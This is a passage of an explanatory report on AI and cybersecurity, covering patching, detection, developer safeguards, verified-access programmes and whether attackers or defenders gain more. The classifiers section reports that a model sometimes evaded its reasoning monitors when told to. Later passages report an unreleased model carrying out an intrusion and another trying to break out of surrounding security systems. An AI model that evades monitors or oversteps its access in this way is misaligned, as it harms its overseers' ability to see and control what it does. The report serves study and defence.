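An exploit that arrives four days earlier makes little difference to the slow organisation, which was already exposed for more than five weeks. Halving its installation time would make a far bigger difference. Faster exploits matter most to organisations that already patch quickly, since they can lose their entire lead over attackers.

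The formula leaves out how dangerous each day of exposure is. Cheap agents make small targets worth attacking, so a clinic that attackers used to ignore could now be attacked within the same 38 days.

### Which patches to install first

An organisation can't install every patch at once, and it doesn't need to. Tens of thousands of new flaws appeared in 2025, but many were in products it doesn't use. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to deal with that year, up from 11 in 2024. That number is manageable, yet the organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38%.

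CISA built the catalogue so that organisations could rank flaws by actual exploitation instead of theoretical severity. Its Binding Operational Directive 22-01 (2021) generally gave US federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, and CISA recommended that everyone else use the list too. But CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone. Abbasi reports that the best organisations also predict which flaws attackers will want and patch those first. The organisations in Qualys's data as a whole closed 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw.

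The *Vulnerability management* guidance (2024) from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to update by default, without first making a case for each patch. It recommends finishing within five days for internet-facing services, seven for operating systems and ordinary applications, and 14 for internal systems. An organisation that met the five-day target would have been well ahead of the 43-day median, but could still have been a day late for the attacks on PaperCut and BeyondTrust users.

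Automatic updates are the easiest way to meet such targets, particularly for a clinic with no security staff. But they can break something the clinic relies on, or install malware if an attacker has taken over the supplier's account, as happened with the Claude Code extension for Cursor. A larger organisation can update a few machines first and the rest a day later if nothing goes wrong. Because of the delay, this suits an accounting program better than a login page that attackers are already exploiting.

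### Systems that have to wait

Some systems can't be patched quickly. A hospital may have to wait for the maker of a scanner to test an update, and a factory may be able to restart a controller only during a planned shutdown. Other products are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. In its catalogue, CISA commonly tells agencies to stop using a product if no patch or other protection is available, but a hospital with only one scanner may be unable to do so.

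The organisation can instead make the system harder to reach. The scanner needs to send images to the hospital's records system, but it rarely needs to accept connections from the internet or from the computers in reception. Blocking those connections doesn't fix the flaw, but it removes most of the ways to exploit it. Similarly, the booking company has to keep its booking page public but can restrict its administration page to a private network.

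Equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and remote-access devices, is harder to protect because it has to be reachable from the internet. In Google's 2026 data, 14% of the exploited flaws were in edge and security devices. Many of these devices can't run the software that detects attacks on ordinary computers, so Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) advises watching the traffic that passes through them.

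### Detecting and containing an intrusion

Installing patches quickly doesn't prevent zero-day attacks, which begin before a patch exists, and a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. When Citrix patched two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler devices in September 2026, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before they updated.

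Traditional detection looks for known traces, such as a particular malicious file or the address of an attacker's server. Kutscher warns that this is no longer enough, since attackers change both quickly. AI makes the problem worse. For example, a Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Behavioural detection looks for unusual activity instead. A receptionist at a clinic might open 80 bookings in a day, so an account that opens 20,000 in an hour should raise an alarm whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent. The clinic will also get some false alarms, such as when it moves its records to a new system.

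Agents can be easier to spot than careful human intruders. According to Riley, Google found that tools left to run without restrictions leave obvious traces. This advantage may not last, because operators can tell their agents to slow down. It also helps only if somebody reads the alarms. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted 14 days before anyone noticed. Intrusions involving one espionage tool lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their records for only 90 days.

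At the other extreme, the attacker at the internet provider reached subscriber records in about seven minutes. A person woken by an alert can't respond that fast, so the first response, such as disconnecting the affected machine or suspending the account, has to be automatic. If the alarm is false, the response itself does damage. Automatic disconnection is easy to justify for one office computer but much harder for the server that runs a hospital's records.

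Containment limits what an intruder can do before anyone responds. Mandiant recommends isolating the systems that control all the others, and giving administrators their powers only for as long as a job requires. It also recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter or delete, on a network that doesn't accept the organisation's ordinary passwords, because ransomware groups now look for and destroy backups before demanding money.

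## Safeguards and restricted access at AI developers

Patching and detection protect victims, but AI developers can also try to stop attackers by making their models refuse to help or by denying some people access. No safeguard works every time, so developers use several together. Nearly all of these safeguards also get in the way of honest security work.

### Refusals

Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline so that it learns to decline similar ones. This works best when a request's purpose is openly harmful. According to Cycode, a security company, Anthropic blocks all users from writing ransomware with its models, but it can lift its block on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, for users it has checked.

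OpenAI has published an example of how GPT-5.5's responses change when a user has verified access. Asked for an exploit for a publicly known flaw, the model declined under ordinary access and offered tools to check whether a system was vulnerable or under attack. With verified access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. A tester with ordinary access could therefore learn that a clinic needed the patch, but couldn't use the model to show the clinic what an attacker would do if the flaw were left unpatched.

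OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. That was up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker who fails once can try again. The test covered only the models' own refusals, and other safeguards might have blocked some of the remaining requests.

The 91.5% figure does not measure how often Astra refuses honest requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate for security work. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. If OpenAI wrongly classified a security researcher's account as high-risk, the researcher would lose help with ordinary work.

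### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and can block a response the model would otherwise give. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as well as its text. Classifiers also pass suspicious requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked requests is malicious. The developer can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but the classifier will miss more attacks.

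Astra's classifiers also check for actions by the model that its user did not authorise. OpenAI warns that the classifiers may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops. If a company leaves an agent to repair its software overnight, a false alarm could leave the work unfinished in the morning.

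These monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### Bans and shared warnings

Some misuse becomes obvious only over days or weeks, when investigators review an account's requests together. They can then ban the account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it studied. A ban interrupts an operation, but the attacker keeps any exploits and stolen data, and can open another account or switch to another model.

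Bans can also come late. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. Other AI developers can then look for the same attacker among their own users, and victims can search their networks for traces. This places little burden on honest users. The main drawback is that attackers also read published warnings and can change whatever gave them away.

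It is hard to measure how much misuse these safeguards prevent. Anthropic found no malicious hacking involving its Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harm. But its results would not include misuse it failed to detect.

### Verified access

If requests alone don't show whether a user is a penetration tester or a thief, the developer can check who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the hacking safeguards for people who pass such a check. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

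| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and organisations' own attack teams | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
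| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants also need background checks for their staff and proof that they do this work, such as an industry accreditation. A small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

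Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that its filters still sometimes block permitted work. By default, approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems or on independent research, such as looking for flaws for a bounty. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval. Most members must also let Anthropic keep records of their use, which may deter companies with confidential code.

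The programme is also meant to make stolen accounts less useful. Members who use API keys must replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, early in 2026. In April it added tiers that gave more capable tools to users who accepted more checks, up to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it added tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A successor followed on 5 November, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers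 set.

In April 2025, Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations, professionals and non-profits for research.

Identity checks make people easier to trace, but they don't prove that someone is honest. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. A developer that looked only at those reports would have taken the attacker for a successful security researcher.

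### Holding back a release

The most restrictive option is to give a new model to very few people. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios. They could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. By October, Anthropic had opened later Mythos models to anyone who qualified for Defense Access, including individuals.

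OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development while it improved the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with members of Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It also acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

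Withholding a model from release does not restrict what it does inside the company. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI then built a test imitating the incident's conditions. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

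### Thresholds for hacking ability

Safety frameworks are meant to specify in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" hacking ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" ability needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model in September.

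Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence for this decision because the model might have seen some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it found during the test. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

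These results are impressive, but a few targets may not count as "many" systems. The wording is open to interpretation, and OpenAI decides how to interpret it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. For Astra, OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which required it to do more before release.

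Under the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the hacking threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This standard is closer to what people worry about than a test score, but it is much harder to measure because there are few controlled trials of how much AI helps hackers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal hacking threshold in 2025, but it listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more study and might need stronger safeguards.

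The different approaches make it hard to compare models. A developer could truthfully say that its model had crossed no hacking threshold because the developer had not set one, or because nobody had measured the harm.

### Whether restricted access favours large firms

Glasswing gave an early advantage to organisations that Anthropic had selected, including Microsoft and Cisco. Verification also favours large companies, which already have background checks, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms. Two freelance testers may have to wait a year before their firm is old enough to qualify for Red Team Access. In October, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to decide on these applications because of high demand. Such delays hurt a firm that relies on one big contract more than they hurt a bank.

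The smallest organisations rarely apply for access. A clinic with no security staff, for example, depends on outside firms and their products. Anthropic now approves services in which a firm's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, and some defensive products, but not yet products that let customers instruct the model themselves.

The best reply is that small organisations run large companies' software. If Microsoft uses the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a clinic that uses Windows benefits without using the model itself. Individuals can also now apply for Defense Access and get a decision in about two days. However, verification is available only with paid access, and users on the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use the Mythos models. A volunteer maintainer may therefore have to pay to protect software that others use for free.

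This reply works well for widely used products but much less well for the booking company, because no large firm has any reason to examine its program. The company needs its own access or a testing firm that has it, and the longer it waits, the more exposed it is to attackers who don't wait for approved access.

### What the safeguards cannot reach

Many steps in an attack look harmless alone, as the small tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign did. Developers can examine several conversations together, as OpenAI now does for high-risk accounts, but this means keeping and analysing more of their customers' data. It also can't detect steps the attacker gives to another company's model.

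Identity checks don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen account, because the developer verified the account's owner. Criminals trade in stolen API keys, and a key from a company with verified access would be worth more than an ordinary one. Short-lived keys and device restrictions reduce this risk, but they don't help if the attacker controls a computer that an approved employee is using.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or ban anyone from using it. AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes such a model refuse requests. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open-weight models also help some defenders. For example, a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and nobody else can switch it off during an emergency.

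Restrictions on closed models help mostly in the months before open-weight models catch up, and only if defenders have the access they need to find and fix flaws in that time.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 AI developers also had to decide how to handle dangerous discoveries their models made. The most serious concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. A weakness in this mathematics affects every product that relies on it, however well programmers wrote the code. No patch can repair it, so people have to replace the method, which can take years. In the meantime, someone who has copied encrypted data can keep it and read it later.

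Anthropic published its first findings in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

Other findings stayed secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. According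 to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be correct if the danger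 is serious but still some way off.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The statement did not name the affected methods, but said the US government's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

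Outsiders can't check the findings while they remain secret, but an official in another government has given them some support. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are now the ones who know where the internet's cryptography fails.

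The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy for discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it. Mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave defenders ignorant without stopping their opponents. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard in the field.

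The strongest counterargument comes from intelligence officials, who, according to VandeHei, feared that China could steal the companies' work. Stolen research could give an opponent an attack it would not have found for years. Goldwasser's argument is most convincing if rivals are close to the same discoveries anyway, while the officials' argument is most convincing if American companies are far ahead and poorly protected. The joint statement announced no pause. It cited Goldwasser's argument and said the companies had tightened security around their most capable models, which addresses the officials' concern only if that security is effective.

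### Government powers over capable models

The request to pause was part of wider, mostly hidden oversight. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, partly because the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff for the job. Secrecy can protect details of a dangerous ability, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the agency applies the same standard to every company or holds back tools that defenders need.

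California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition would cover an attack on a power grid, but hardly any of the thefts and extortion attempts documented so far.

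The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the act lists hacking as one of them. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop its official distribution but would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

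## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Withholding a model gives defenders more time, but people who have seen the same evidence disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more once both have the model. They differ mainly on whether flaws run out, whether both sides find the same ones, who gets the best models first, and who bears the losses when protection fails.

### Three forecasts

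Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect attackers to gain, at least in the near future. Many badly protected organisations escape attack today because skilled attackers are scarce and choose targets that pay well, and cheap AI agents remove this accidental protection. As evidence of weak defences, they cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Badly protected organisations usually raise their security spending only after a damaging attack, so many will be hurt before they improve. Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), also expects a more dangerous short term, because many systems can't be patched or simply aren't, and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing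 it.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI favours defenders. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort on one bug that automatic tools missed, while Firefox's engineers had to protect the whole browser. If a model finds such bugs cheaply, the engineers can find them too, and fix them. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, and none that was beyond an elite human researcher. It concludes that "the defects are finite". Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, since they can fix bugs before new code ships, but it thinks attackers could lead at first if AI developers release models carelessly. According to Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*, Galina Antova, who runs the defence start-up Kai, said in November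 that defenders could have a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months. Kai would profit from the spending that this forecast calls for.

In *Dichotomies* (2026), Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks both camps exaggerate. Ellis expects AI to make security work faster and more urgent without changing its fundamentals. AI might be able to rewrite much of today's software within 18 months, but Ellis doesn't believe anyone could deploy the new versions that fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this view. It found that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack, and that the balance depends partly on choices about access, funding and standards. For example, a criminal can use a tool that fails half the time, but a power company needs assurance that a defensive AI tool is reliable before installing it, and there is no standard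 way to test this.

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Schneier accepts the first for the next few years and the second for the long term. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe that explains how both can be true. When both sides invest little, extra effort helps attackers, because the defender has probably missed any flaw they find. When both invest heavily, extra effort helps defenders, who can hope to find nearly every flaw. Mozilla is close to the point where extra effort helps defenders, while most clinics are at the stage where it helps attackers.

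### Whether flaws run out

The defenders' case depends on fixing flaws faster than new ones appear. Long before language models, Rescorla doubted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that fixing flaws helps much. He could not rule out from his data that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that patching barely improves it.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, whose developers take unusual care over security. They followed 15 versions over 7.5 years. Unchanged code from before the study made up 61% of the final version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became significantly less frequent. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD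 and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

A falling rate of discovery can mean that few flaws remain, or that people have found most of what their methods can reach. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD after the rate of discovery there had been falling for years. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that a team at Arizona State University used older GPT models to find about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Better workflows around the models raised the total to about 600, and training on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. The team could no longer write reports fast enough to keep up. Each improvement in method uncovered more flaws, so nobody can yet say how close the kernel is to running out of them.

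New code matters as much as the old stock. If a program gains n flaws a year and its maintainers remove a share r of the stock each year, the stock settles where additions equal removals:

stock = n / r

If 100 new flaws appear each year and 20% of existing flaws are removed each year, the total settles at 500. If AI raises the share removed to 60%, the total falls to about 167. But if AI-written code also triples the number of new flaws, the total returns to 500. Checking code before release reduces the number of new flaws, which is why Anthropic's forecast puts so much weight on it. Mozilla also warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then appear in them faster than tools can find them.

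### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Fixing many flaws does little against an attacker whose flaws the defenders keep missing. In 2017, when governments were debating whether to keep zero-days secret, researchers tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw. The think tank RAND found that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in one stockpile after a year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. The average zero-day in the study survived for 6.9 years, according to RAND's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Harvard's Belfer Center put rediscovery at 15 to 20% within a year, and 20% within 90 days for Android. The data differed, and both studies predate AI search, but even the higher estimate meant that an attacker could usually keep a flaw for a year.

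By 2026, different people were finding the same bugs more often in at least some software. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said the same bug was being reported by two different people every day, which "never happened before", in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). In May the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, said duplicate reports from people running the same AI tools had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers often find bugs discovered with AI on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Kernel developers have since treated these bugs as hard to keep secret, and an attacker would also have trouble keeping them secret.

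Controlled tests show less overlap. The three models in Echo's comparison, for instance, had only one issue in common. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the contrast by showing that some flaws are obvious to almost any model, while finding others depends on the model and on luck. The researchers gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had already found with AI. With background notes on the code and four attempts each, every model found a common set of 21 flaws, and all of them missed another 11. The best model found 65 flaws in four attempts, while four different models with one attempt each found a combined 68 on average.

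The same model can also produce different findings when it scans the same code again. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned the same code five times. Of the 161 findings that did not match a reference list, 80 appeared in only one scan, although some of these may be false alarms. Of Claude's 158 findings that did match the list, 134 appeared in all five scans.

Attackers and defenders also find fewer of the same flaws when one side has a weaker model. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers gave public models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. If either side had only one of these models and the other had Mythos, the weaker side would have missed most of the six. *HoF-Bench* is limited evidence that cheap models can repeat most of what AI finds, because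 its flaws came from AISLE's own system.

### A model with 20 flaws

A simple calculation shows how much these questions matter. Suppose an attacker holds 20 secret flaws, and defenders independently find and fix 60% of all flaws in the same software. The attacker's flaws are as likely as any others to be among them, so the attacker keeps 8 on average. More generally:

usable flaws = A × (1 − o × i)

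Here A is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker holds, o is the share of those that defenders also find and fix, and i is the share of victims who have installed the fixes. The result is an average over all victims.

| Situation | o | i | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search, everyone installs the fixes | 60% | 100% | 8 |
| Both sides use the same model | 90% | 100% | 2 |
| The attacker searches where defenders don't | 30% | 100% | 14 |
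| Independent search, half install the fixes | 60% | 50% | 14 |
| Same model, half install the fixes | 90% | 50% | 11 |
| Same model, nobody installs the fixes | 90% | 0% | 20 |

Sharing a model cuts the attacker's stock of usable flaws from 8 to 2 if everyone installs the fixes, but only from 14 to 11 if half do. The figure of 14 is the average of the 8 flaws usable against victims who install the fixes and the 20 usable against those who don't.

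Users who don't install the fixes may be worse off than before. If the software has 100 flaws and an attacker knows 20 of them, defenders might publish fixes for 60, including 12 that the attacker already knew. The attacker can study the patches to learn about the other 48, so a clinic that installs nothing could be open to 68 flaws instead of 20. This is the worst case, since it assumes that the attacker can turn every patch into an exploit. The example shows why Schneier agrees with Mozilla only on the assumption that fixes reach users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

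Removing most flaws also does little against an attacker who wants a specific target and needs only one flaw to get in. At 60% overlap, the chance that defenders fix all 20 flaws is about 1 in 27,000 (0.6²⁰). At 90% overlap, it is still only 12%. A spy agency targeting one ministry that uses all of the software will therefore almost certainly have a flaw left to use. A gang that attacks everyone it can reach loses much more. If each flaw exposes a different thousand organisations, going from 20 flaws to 8 cuts the gang's possible victims from 20,000 to 8,000.

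But attackers often need more than one flaw. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that most attacks take several steps, and defenders can detect any of them. Layers of protection like Firefox's also help, because an attacker has to get through every layer. Suppose an attacker holds four flaws and defenders have a 60% chance of fixing each one. If one unfixed flaw is enough, the attacker still gets in 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). If the flaws are split evenly between two layers and the attacker needs one from each, the chance drops to 41%, or (1 − 0.6²)².

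The result depends most on how many of the attacker's flaws defenders also find, how many victims install the fixes, and the assumption that the attacker's stock of flaws stays at 20. If AI doubles that stock to 40, defenders have to find 80% of the attacker's flaws, instead of 60%, to leave 8. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument follows from the same arithmetic. When each side independently finds a share p of 100 flaws, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders haven't found. That is 9 when both find 10%, 25 when both find half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers first and defenders later, provided that victims install the fixes and new code doesn't replace the fixed flaws with new ones.

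The calculation also covers only software flaws, and most breaches in Verizon's data began in other ways, such as with a stolen password. This is the strongest support for Ellis's view, since finding every flaw in a program would leave those other routes open.

### What a head start achieved

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures the effect of early access through Project Glasswing. It compares 13 American firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, from October 2025 to September 2026. Mosk compared proportional changes in published flaws so that a constant difference in size between the groups would not affect the result. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access published about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The increase for high-impact flaws was about 150%.

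The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, though that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The main comparison also measures the effect of Mythos relative to the AI tools that Chinese firms already had.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using. The number of exploited flaws did not change. In terms of the 20-flaw calculation, the overlap was low. The fixes may still prevent attacks later, and Mosk notes that attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in this period before the launch. The numbers are small enough that the study could have missed a moderate rise or fall in attacks. The study is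 good evidence that defenders can find and fix far more flaws without a surge in attacks, but weak evidence that their customers are safer, since it did not observe who installed the patches.

Some of the benefit spread beyond the selected firms. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the decline may reflect a trend that began before the launch.

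The value of a head start depends on its length. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which is long enough to search a browser for flaws and update it, but not to replace the controllers in a power station. Once both sides have similar models, the one with more computing power can run more searches. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends that the United States protect this advantage. Some defenders may have no head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, poor infrastructure or another country's export rules could cut off a nation's defenders from the best models while its enemies use them.

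### Who pays when protection fails

An organisation may reasonably decide to stay vulnerable if a breach would mostly harm other people. Murphy and Stone point out that companies are rarely liable for the harm a breach does to others, such as people whose card numbers leak. As an invented example, suppose a $20,000 security upgrade cuts a clinic's yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 2%. A breach would cost the clinic $100,000 and its patients $400,000. The upgrade saves the clinic an expected $8,000 a year, and the clinic and its patients together $40,000. If the upgrade lasts only a year, the clinic should expect to lose money by buying it, although the clinic and its patients together would gain.

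A better model doesn't change that decision unless it makes protection much cheaper. Liability or patching rules could change it, so people who think institutions decide the outcome care more about such rules than about who has the best model. AI developers also make choices whose consequences fall on others. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic alone decided which critical systems to defend first, and that if it misses something in the software of a hospital or power grid, people "who never had a say" will suffer.

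### How the balance differs between victims

Large cloud companies are the most likely to gain. They have the source code, early access to models and the staff to use them, and they can update their own servers without waiting for customers. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites ordinary cloud applications as an example of systems whose flaws may be hard to find but are easy to verify and patch. However, these companies also face the most determined attackers, who may need only one remaining flaw to break in.

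Small organisations gain where someone else maintains their software. If the booking company ran one copy of its program for all two thousand clinics, instead of sending each clinic an update, a single repair would protect them all. It would also let attackers steal everyone's data from one place, as suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did through one software provider. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* argues that improvements at large companies don't "trickle down" to school districts or county water utilities at all. That is too strong for widely used products such as Windows, but closer to the truth for custom programs and old servers that nobody maintains, which cheap mass attacks are most likely to find.

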